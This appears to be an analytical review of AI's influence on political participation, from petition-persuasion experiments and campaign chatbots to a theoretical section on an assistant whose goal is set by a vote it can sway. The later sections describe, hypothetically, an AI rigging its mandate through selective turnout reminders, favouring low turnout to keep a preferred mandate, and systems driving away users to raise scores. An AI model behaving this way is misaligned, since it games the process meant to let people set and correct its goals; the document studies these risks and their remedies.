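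Larger samples can reduce the role of chance, but they do not help if the same kinds of people keep declining. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from 15,000 people, using representative samples from five countries, and found that these preferences varied substantially more than the answers of the language models they tested. The more people differ, the more a panel's conclusions depend on who joins it.

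So far, companies have been free to ignore the results, which limits what anyone could gain by influencing who takes part. In September 2026, Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global assembly that is meant to have more influence. They want it to be independent of AI companies and national governments so that rivals can trust it when it calls for slower development. If its decisions had real force, companies, governments and any AI system that helped with recruitment would have much more to gain from influencing who accepted an invitation.

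## Conversational AI that moves people to act

Facebook's election-day banner gave everyone who saw it much the same message, whereas a chatbot can respond to a person's objections, help them make a plan and then ask again. Most research on AI persuasion has measured whether such conversations change opinions. Two papers published in 2026 also measured what people did afterwards, and found sizable effects on signing petitions and giving money. It is still unknown whether a conversation with a modern AI model also gets people to vote.

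### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies of 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. They then had a text conversation with a leading AI model, lasting about seven minutes on average. For roughly 80% of participants, the researchers had instructed the model to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The rest were a control group and discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

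Everyone then had the chance to sign the petition. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Responses analyzed | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Effect on signing the petition (points) | +12.8 | +19.7 |
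| Effect on choosing the petition's sponsor to receive a donation (points) | +11.3 | +6.1 |

In the first study, the AI conversations also led participants to give about 8 pence more of a small bonus to the sponsor. The effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

The second study compared eight ways of prompting the model. Telling it to give facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest effect of the eight. Having it help people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose freely among all the techniques raised signing by 23.7 points. The same factual prompt had raised signing by about 12 points in the first study, so better techniques probably explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The second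 study also used newer models and some different petitions.

Neither study included a leaflet or an email making the same request, so the studies do not show how much of the effect depended on conversation, or on AI. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that many had smaller effects. But those experiments differed widely in the people approached and the requests made.

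### Opinions and actions

The researchers also checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. They compared 15 conditions in the first study, each a combination of AI model and conversation type, and eight in the second, one for each prompt. The correlation between the effects on opinions and signatures was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

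With so few conditions, these correlations are very imprecise. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to +0.55 for the first study and from −0.60 to +0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The effects on signing also varied little between prompts, so there was little variation for opinion change to predict. A correlation across conditions also does not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

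The results for factual information are more convincing. In both studies, opinions changed more in conditions where participants felt they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but the correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The factual prompt was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. A developer who tested only for opinion change could therefore misidentify the most influential prompt.

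Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that strong supporters' limited room to move up a seven-point scale does not explain this pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main results.

An opinion survey could miss the effect of an AI system that changes who votes. Suppose the system talks to 500 supporters and 500 opponents of a proposal, and gets 100 supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. Support stays at 50%, so a study of opinions would find no effect, even though the proposal gained 100 votes.

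If this pattern holds in elections, sending everyone the same one-sided appeal could cause differential mobilization, because the people who acted on it would mostly be those who already agreed. The sender would not need to predict anyone's politics, unlike Facebook in Zittrain's thought experiment.

### Raising money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI model with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and the AI each talked by text to people who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the same charity. The canvassers received £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

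Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The ratio of about three to one is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, though they usually do much of their work face to face.

Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This share is more relevant to voting than the size of gifts, because each voter has only one vote, however enthusiastic they become.

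About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. An effect that fades over months could still matter in an election if the conversation took place the day before, but nobody measured donations between the two decisions.

### Experiments that measured voting

The closest test of turnout predates modern AI models. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) studied Resistbot, a chatbot for political messages. A simple reminder with polling places and hours raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot's own earlier experiments had found smaller effects. The recipients had already chosen to use a political chatbot. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann a small fee, but had no right to review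 the paper.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot based on a modern language model before California's November 2024 election. They randomly gave participants either the official voter guide or the chatbot, which answered questions using the guide. Among the 901 people who answered the survey after the election, turnout was lower in the chatbot group by 2.3 percentage points in the presidential race (standard error 1.8) and by 0.7 points on the ballot measure participants had read about (standard error 2.3), but neither difference was statistically significant.

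This is weak evidence about mobilization. The chatbot did not urge anyone to vote, the comparison group also received useful information, and turnout was self-reported. About 93% of the comparison group said they had voted for president, which left little room for an increase.

Two other studies of neutral chatbots asked about intentions. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, an AI voter guide increased the stated intention to vote among 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Macdonald (2026) reports that in trials with young Americans who supported no party, a chatbot improved knowledge of party positions but had little effect on "voting intention". That phrase may refer to which party they would choose. Even when people say they will vote, they often don't.

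The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project planned a randomized trial of an election chatbot for the November 2026 midterms that would measure the likelihood of voting, among other outcomes. The trial may also be unable to detect a small effect. If turnout is near 50%, a trial needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change. The larger of the two petition studies had fewer than 10,000 participants in total.

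### AI campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns are already using conversational AI without waiting for such trials. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that train chatbots to answer voters in a candidate's style. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about half of the 100 campaigns it wanted for 2026.

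The practice has spread even to candidates who dislike AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, opposed new data centers that lacked local support and described himself as personally "pretty against AI". CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that his campaign still used chatbots to text voters because he saw them as another way to make people feel heard. Some campaign chatbots only ask voters about their concerns, while others try to change their minds.

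Few recipients have a long conversation. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It said 5 to 10% of people reply, and 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. These figures come from the company itself and measure attention rather than votes.

People may also resent being contacted by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine contact from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a person would contact them, others that an AI chatbot would. People rated the AI version 0.5 to 0.6 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought worse of the organization behind it, but they were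 just as willing to take part in the conversation.

Every participant imagined hearing from the other side, so the penalty may be smaller for the people a campaign most wants to mobilize. The penalty also depends on people knowing they are dealing with AI. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the use of AI in the first message, according to NPR. In the petition studies, by contrast, the AI hid its purpose until the researchers explained it at the end.

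### Wrong answers about how to vote

A chatbot can also affect turnout by accident, for example by giving a registration deadline later than the real one. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that elections are a hard subject for AI models because the rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on a test from October 2026, in which researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI services. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go to vote on the wrong day. Performance varied greatly between services. On voting questions, Anthropic's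 Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used its programming interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers.

The Washington Post found more basic failures in 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they gave the right district only about 41% of the time overall. States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, found that accuracy was improving but that chatbots often failed to direct voters to official sources.

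The effect on national turnout was probably small. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. Suppose all of them asked one question about voting logistics, 5.9% got a misleading answer, and one in ten of those people then failed to vote:

0.08 × 0.059 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or about one voter in 2,000

Such losses might not affect both sides equally, because a wrong registration deadline mainly hurts people who have recently moved or never registered, and an error about one state's rules affects only that state. If more people come to rely on chatbots, the same error rate will also lead to more lost votes.

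### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded phone call meant to lower turnout. An AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November and said that voting in the primary would help Republicans. In fact, voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

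Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to arranging the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the plan. Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it.

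Nobody measured whether the calls kept people at home. Officials estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. If 1% of recipients stayed home as a result, that would have meant 50 to 250 fewer votes in a primary that Biden won easily. Unlike a conversational system, the recording could not respond to a listener who doubted it.

### From petitions to votes

For the petition effects to carry over to turnout, people would first have to agree to talk. Participants in the petition studies received about £12 an hour to do so, while most recipients of a campaign text ignore it. The effect across everyone a campaign contacts is

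share who have a conversation × effect of the conversation on turnout

If 1% of the people texted have a conversation, and it raises their turnout by the full 19.7 points found in the second petition study, average turnout among everyone texted rises by about 0.2 points. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms. If the conversation instead has the 1.8-point effect of Resistbot's reminder, the average gain is only about 0.02 points. 25,000 conversations would produce roughly 4,900 extra votes with the larger effect and 450 with the smaller one.

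The effect on voting is unlikely to reach 19.7 points, even among people who do talk to the AI. Participants could sign the petition within minutes, whereas a voter may have to register weeks ahead, remember the date and travel to a polling place. The conversation would also have to reach supporters who would otherwise stay home, but people who reply at length to a political text are probably more interested in politics than average and may already be planning to vote.

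Elections also let opponents respond. A petition records only supporters, so a conversation that annoys an opponent doesn't hurt the organizers. In an election, the same conversation could remind that opponent to vote, and a rival campaign could use its own AI to mobilize the other side.

These obstacles are smaller in an online vote. In Brazil's participatory budgeting vote, where one email linked to the ballot, messages raised turnout by 4.7 points. A chatbot that people already use would not need to persuade strangers to reply to a text. If its developer held an online vote among its users, the chatbot could discuss the question, ask for a vote and link to the ballot in one conversation.

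## An AI that takes its goals from a vote it can affect

Suppose a developer lets the users of an AI assistant vote on its goal, and the assistant adopts the winning option. The same assistant also reminds people to vote. This case is hypothetical, but researchers have worked out much of the relevant theory while studying machines that learn their goals from people.

The ballot offers two mandates, X and Y, and the assistant will receive a score for how well it carries out the winning mandate. It expects to score 10 under X and 6 under Y, perhaps because X is easier. If the assistant does nothing, X wins with probability 0.3. If it sends reminders to a bloc that mostly supports X, the probability rises to 0.8.

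No reminders: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

Reminders to one bloc: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

A system that chooses whatever has the highest expected score will send the reminders. Every reminder is true and no voter changes their mind, but the extra two points do not mean that users are better off. Users may well prefer Y done fairly well to X done perfectly.

In general,

gain = change in X's probability of winning × (score under X − score under Y)

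The gain is zero if the assistant expects the same score under both mandates, and largest when the vote is close. Raising X's chances from 0.3 to 0.8 is a big change but possible. In the earlier example of two equal blocs, if forecasts of the margin have a standard deviation of 700 votes, the reminders would have to raise turnout in the first bloc by about 4.8 points, roughly what messages achieved in Brazil's online budget vote. An increase of 0.39 points, the direct effect of Facebook's 2010 message, would raise X's chances only from 0.30 to 0.34 and the expected score by 0.16. But reminders cost almost nothing, so even this small gain could be worth it to the assistant.

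### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyze machines that are still learning what to aim for while they act. Their definitions use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the voting example |
|---|---|---|
| hₙ | A complete history of the machine's actions and observations | Whether it sent reminders, and which option won |
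| hₘ | The history up to some earlier point | For example, before it has done anything |
| π | A policy, or rule for choosing actions | "Send reminders" or "send nothing" |
| μ | An environment, or one way the world might be | What everyone wants, and who would vote with or without a reminder |
| ξ | The prior, or how probable the machine considers each environment at the start | Its initial beliefs about the electorate |
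| R | A reward function, which gives every complete history a score | The scoring rule for X or for Y |
| ρ | The learning process, which turns a complete history into probabilities for each R | "The winner becomes the mandate" |
| η | A rule that sets the probabilities for each R from the environment alone | "The mandate is whatever most eligible people want" |

The learning process gives each reward function a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ). Weighting the reward functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function for each history:

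e(hₙ) = sum over all R of P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R

The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any hₘ, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

sum over all hₙ of P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(hₙ)

The process is *riggable* if the AI's policy changes the expected result. The vote in the example is riggable because the expected result is 30% X's reward function and 70% Y's if the assistant sends no reminders, but 80% X's and 20% Y's if it sends them.

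A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η satisfies the following equation for every R and every hₙ:

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = sum over all μ of P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the machine's history affects only P(μ | hₙ, ξ), its beliefs about which environment it is in. Facts about the environment determine the goal, and the machine's actions can reveal those facts but not change them. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

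Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the child has no idea what either will say, and so considers both equally likely to say "banker", the process is unriggable, but the answer can still depend on which parent the child asks.

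Choosing which bloc to remind is much like choosing which parent to ask. An assistant can expect to help X by reminding one bloc only if it has some idea how the blocs lean. An assistant that talks with its users every day would probably have a fairly good idea.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess program will play, and the program earns a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded color, so the process is unriggable. But the program reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

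A riggable process can also lead a machine to accept a lower score under every possible goal. Suppose that sending reminders takes effort and costs the assistant one point under either mandate. Its expected score is then

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2

This is still more than 7.2, so the AI sends them, even though it would have carried out either mandate better without them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the process is unriggable. For any riggable process, it happens under some relabeling of the reward functions.

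They also tested a simulated robot that could collect money, collect a stethoscope or first ask a parent which to pursue. When the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", it never asked. Its goal therefore remained an even mix of the two careers, and it went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own mixed goal but −0.1 by the goal the parents would have given it. A robot that could not influence its goal collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

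### A vote as a mandate or as evidence

If the AI's goal is set directly by the result of the vote, the AI can influence its goal by changing who votes. The developer could instead make the goal what most eligible voters want, and treat the result as evidence of that. Reminders can change who votes but not what most eligible voters want, so this approach fits the definition of uninfluenceable learning.

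Suppose that before the vote the assistant puts the probability that most eligible people want X at 0.4. The vote is an imperfect guide because turnout is uneven. If the assistant knows how its reminders affect turnout, Bayes' rule gives the following conclusions:

| | No reminders | Reminders to one bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that X wins if most eligible people want X | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance that X wins if most want Y | 0.10 | 0.70 |
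| Overall chance that X wins | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Probability that most want X, after X wins | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| Probability that most want X, after Y wins | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Average of these two, weighted by how often each option wins | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One-sided reminders make X likely to win in any case, so a win for X is weak evidence. The assistant discounts the win, and its belief stays at 0.40 on average. If it weights the two scores by that belief, it expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 points whether or not it sends the reminders.

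Sending reminders can even lower the learner's expected score. Suppose it must commit to one option and scores nothing if most eligible people wanted the other. Its expected score is then 5.64 points without reminders and 4.88 with them, because a skewed vote gives it less information. This kind of learner therefore has an incentive to favor a representative turnout.

However, treating the vote as evidence lets the assistant overrule it. In the right-hand column, even if X wins, the assistant will still assign a slightly higher probability to most people wanting Y. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the developer holds a vote. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons, such as better decisions, from non-instrumental ones. Correcting for uneven turnout makes sense if the purpose is to make a better decision, but if people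 have a right to decide the matter themselves, an AI that replaces the result with its own estimate violates that right. Some of the people who did not vote may also have been content to leave the decision to others.

A third possibility is a counterfactual mandate. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a machine to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That is highly riggable, because the machine can write the goal itself. It becomes uninfluenceable if the instruction refers to the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had turned the machine on. For a vote, the mandate would be what the result would have been if the assistant had contacted nobody. X would then have a probability of 0.3 whatever the assistant did, and the mandate would respect people's own decisions not to vote. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*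 (2019) concludes that a machine with such a goal would have an incentive to interfere with its reward function only to bring it closer to the counterfactual one. But once the assistant has sent reminders, people can only estimate what the result would have been without them.

All of this assumes that the assistant cannot change what people want. If it can, the goal has to refer to people's views at a particular time, such as before the campaign. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can change, and finds that each one either risks allowing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

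### When the turnout model is wrong

To discount the effect of its reminders, the assistant must know how large that effect is. Suppose that its rule for interpreting results ignores the reminders and treats every win for X as if it had happened without help. After reminders, its average belief that most people want X rises to

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.69

The expected score rises from 7.6 to about 8.7, and the process is riggable again. To exploit the error, the assistant would need to predict turnout more accurately than its rule for interpreting votes does. This could happen if the developer fixed the rule in advance and the assistant later learned more about its users. If the assistant's predictions contain the same error as the rule, it will expect no gain from sending reminders, but it will still draw the wrong conclusion from the vote if it sends them for another reason.

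An assistant could just as easily overestimate its influence and dismiss a real majority for X as merely the product of its own reminders.

A good turnout model is hard to build. Researchers call a prediction that changes what it predicts a *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an election forecast that changes how people vote. Several recent results suggest how a turnout model could go wrong.

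A developer that collects opinions only from people who vote does not know what the others would have chosen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a similar gap in systems that get outcome data only for the people they accept, as when a bank learns who repays a loan only among those it lends to. The paper shows that retraining on these cases alone can produce misleading results and keep the system from settling on a stable model.

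Other changes can also hide the assistant's effect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyzes systems that influence their own future data while the world also changes for unrelated reasons. If turnout rises after a reminder, the cause may be the reminder or a news story published that morning. Facebook needed a random control group to tell the difference.

Testing the model on people the assistant has contacted may not reveal the error. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, people in a sample behave as a model predicts partly because of its predictions, while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also shows a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it reliably. Its guarantees cover worst cases, so typical errors could be much smaller. But an assistant that contacts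 many voters will learn less about how they would have behaved without being contacted.

### Skewed participation without intent

The assistant in the example calculates that reminders will raise its score. Years before the current generation of AI, researchers showed that machine-learning systems can also change who takes part without making such a calculation.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied groups that leave a service when it works badly for them. In their model, each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

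users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the system's error rate for that group rises. After each round, the developer retrains the system on data from the current users. If one group shrinks slightly by chance, it supplies less data, the retrained system serves it worse, and more of its members leave. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers of users and almost equal accuracy, but in most runs accuracy for one of them fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

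Hashimoto and colleagues also had crowd workers test text-completion software on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked the workers whether they would keep using the software, and used the answers to simulate who would leave. Retention in the minority group was about 0.70 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that gives more weight to examples the model handles badly. The experiment measured stated intentions, since nobody actually left a service.

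Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a news recommender can raise its accuracy at predicting clicks either by improving its predictions or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve the system's score, *revealed* if the training method could teach the system that behavior, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

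Researchers simulated a recommender whose users became more loyal when the top article interested them. In some runs, they trained 20 copies of the recommender side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy rose faster with this selection, but the mix of users also changed faster, usually until a single type remained. Some change in the mix was inevitable in the simulation even without selection. No copy needed to represent getting rid of users as a goal, because copies that happened to get rid of users scored higher and the procedure reproduced them.

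The same could happen with votes. Suppose a developer runs several versions of an assistant in different communities, each with its own vote, and keeps the version with the highest average score. A version whose reminders happen to reach mainly X's supporters would average 9.2, while a version that doesn't affect turnout would average 7.2. The developer would keep the first version, even though neither the developer nor the assistant had planned to influence the vote.

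*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that if the groups a system predicts more accurately grow at the expense of others, its overall accuracy can rise even if the system never changes. If it is right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for another of equal size, its overall accuracy is 80%. Once the first group makes up 80% of users, overall accuracy is 86%, only because more users belong to the group it predicts better. Saig and Rosenfeld also prove that, with ideal retraining, an outcome is stable only if a single group remains. In one simulation with image data, accuracy was 93.5% with both groups and 92.6% with either group alone, but the population still drifted toward a single group. Reweighting the groups in training prevented this. The theory describes the long run and leaves out outside forces, so it does not show how fast a real group would disappear.

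*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies competing services whose users choose partly by habit and partly by which service predicts best for them. A service gets no data from people who choose its rivals, so it does not learn to serve them, and they stay away. The paper proves that this cycle can leave a service with arbitrarily poor accuracy across the whole population, even when a model exists that would serve everyone well.

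There is also some evidence from a commercial music platform, where Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 410 million interactions for *Stay or Stray*. Close to half of the users who mainly chose less popular music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular music. The researchers' model can reproduce this pattern through retraining alone, but the two kinds of users may differ in other ways that affect whether they stay.

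A change in who takes part does not have to favor one side. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that polarization in Reddit's debate about Brexit came from who kept commenting, not from changes of opinion. But after accounting for how active and well connected people were, it found that having more polarized views made almost no difference to whether they stayed.

If people who lose a vote become less likely to take part in the next one, small differences can grow without any reminders. In the example of two equal blocs, X lost by 400 votes. If that defeat lowers turnout in the bloc that favors X from 50% to 47%, X loses the next vote by 1,000. At 44%, it loses by 1,600. An assistant that learns its goals from these results will grow more certain that people want Y, even though just as many still want X.

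### Turnout, recruitment and attendance

In an ordinary vote, the assistant gains when turnout rises among groups that favor the mandate under which it expects to score higher. It may also gain from sending everyone a neutral reminder, since the reminder can favor one side. If the reminder favors X and the assistant expects to score higher under Y, it does better by saying nothing. An outside observer who saw only whether the assistant sent a reminder could not tell why it made that choice.

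A quorum gives the assistant another incentive, similar to the robot's reason for not asking its parents. Suppose the current mandate stays in force if too few people vote, and the assistant expects to score 8 under it. It expects to score only 7.2 from a valid vote without reminders, so it would gain from low turnout on both sides.

In a recruited assembly, far fewer people can change the outcome. Suppose the organizers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents of X, and 185 supporters and 200 opponents accept. If the organizers then draw 100 members at random, supporters have about a 28% chance of a majority. If 60 more supporters accept, the chance rises to about 85%. That increases the expected score by nearly 2.3 points, more than the reminders did in the original example. An assistant that answers questions from people deciding whether to join could therefore have a strong incentive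 to encourage some of them more than others. As with human recruiters, quotas on age and sex might not reveal the difference.

An unintended effect on the vote seems most likely to come through attendance. An assistant might help 100 assembly members follow the discussion, and its developer might judge it by their average rating. If 60 members rate it 9 out of 10 and 40 rate it 5, the average is 7.4. If half of the dissatisfied members then stop coming, the average rises to 8.0, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved. If most of those who leave support Y, the assembly also becomes more likely to choose X.

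### Current models do not learn from live votes

The main objection is that current AI models do not get their goals this way. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the AI model to give answers that this predictor rates highly. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), this approach commonly treats people's choices as noisy evidence of a fixed preference. It is therefore closer to using a vote as evidence than as a mandate.

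Whether an AI can affect who takes part also depends on when people's preferences are collected. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline training, which uses only comparisons that people have already made, from online training, which collects more of them during training. An AI model cannot change who contributed to a finished dataset. Public panels on AI have so far resembled offline training, in that the company collects opinions first and then decides which to use. There appears to be no documented case of an AI system changing its own mandate by influencing turnout.

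The objection is weaker when a developer keeps learning from people who use the product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preference data come from both paid workers and consumers, and lists who provides them as an unresolved question. Users who dislike a model may stop using it and so stop rating it, which is enough to start the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described, even without a vote.

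*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should help shape the objectives and design of AI systems as well as supply data. To correct a bad choice, people need to be able to vote again after the system is in use. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding this would mean settling much of the goal before anyone has seen how the system behaves.

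Another reply is that a language model trained to give good individual answers would have no incentive to influence a vote next month. That would help, but it may be hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues trained simple programs that were meant to maximize only their immediate reward, in a game where giving up some reward now brought more in the next round. Under ordinary training, the programs learned to ignore the later reward. When the researchers repeatedly selected the most successful programs, many learned to give up immediate reward for more later. Regularly moving programs between copies of the game largely solved the problem, but a similar remedy did not work well in the news recommender.

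A system may not act on even a revealed incentive, because it may be unable to predict turnout or may have learned not to interfere with votes. The risk also depends on how the developer organizes the vote. If people choose the mandate once, before training begins, the finished system has no vote to influence. If they vote every year on a system already in use, and that system sends the reminders to vote, it could affect every vote after the first.

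## Ways to make a decision depend less on who turns up

Organizers can correct for uneven turnout when they count the votes. *Reweighting* divides each vote by the turnout rate of the voter's group, so a group counts in proportion to its size, however many of its members vote.

In the example of two equal blocs, turnout was 50% in the bloc that mostly favored X and 52% in the other, and X lost by 400 votes. Weighting each vote by 1 divided by its bloc's turnout gives votes from the first bloc a weight of 2 (1 ÷ 0.50) and votes from the second a weight of about 1.92 (1 ÷ 0.52).

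| | First bloc | Second bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes for X | 17,500 ÷ 0.50 = 35,000 | 7,800 ÷ 0.52 = 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Weighted votes against X | 7,500 ÷ 0.50 = 15,000 | 18,200 ÷ 0.52 = 35,000 | 50,000 |

The weighted result is a tie, which matches the even split among all 100,000 eligible people. If reminders raise turnout in the first bloc to 53%, its weight falls to 1.89 and the result is still a tie.

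Weighting works only if the voters in each group hold the same views as the non-voters. Suppose a sender can pick out individual sympathizers, so that all 1,500 extra voters support X. In an ordinary count, X goes from losing by 0.8% of the vote to winning by 2.1%. In the weighted count, it goes from a tie to winning by 1.7%, so the weights remove only about two-fifths of the swing.

When a group has very low turnout, weights can even make it easier for a sender to shift the result. Suppose 100 people vote in a group of 10,000 and split evenly, so each vote has a weight of 100. Ten more supporters of X would move the weighted margin by about 909 votes, but would move an ordinary count by only ten. Organizers can cap the weights, but then part of the turnout gap remains.

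They also need accurate turnout figures for each group, and surveys often exaggerate turnout. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) reports that 91.6% of respondents in an Estonian survey said they had voted or would vote in the 2023 parliamentary election, but actual turnout was 70.7%. If every group exaggerated by the same proportion, the result would not change, because only the ratio between the weights matters. But if the organizers put turnout in the first bloc at 51% instead of 50%, X loses the weighted count by 392 votes.

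A secret ballot normally hides which group a vote came from. Organizers could attach a group code to each encrypted vote, as the Brazilian agency did, but that protects anonymity only in large groups. They could also ask voters about themselves, but some may not answer. For *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025), researchers weighted volunteers in a voting experiment by their choice in the real election, and had to give zero weight to anyone who had not stated one. According to the paper, such weights reduce the bias of a sample but cannot eliminate it.

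### Software that votes for absentees

Statisticians can also estimate how absentees would have voted from the choices of similar people who did vote. Like reweighting, this fails if similar people want different things. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes using each person's own past votes instead. A program learns from these votes what the person cares about, such as cost or feasibility, and votes on their behalf when they are absent.

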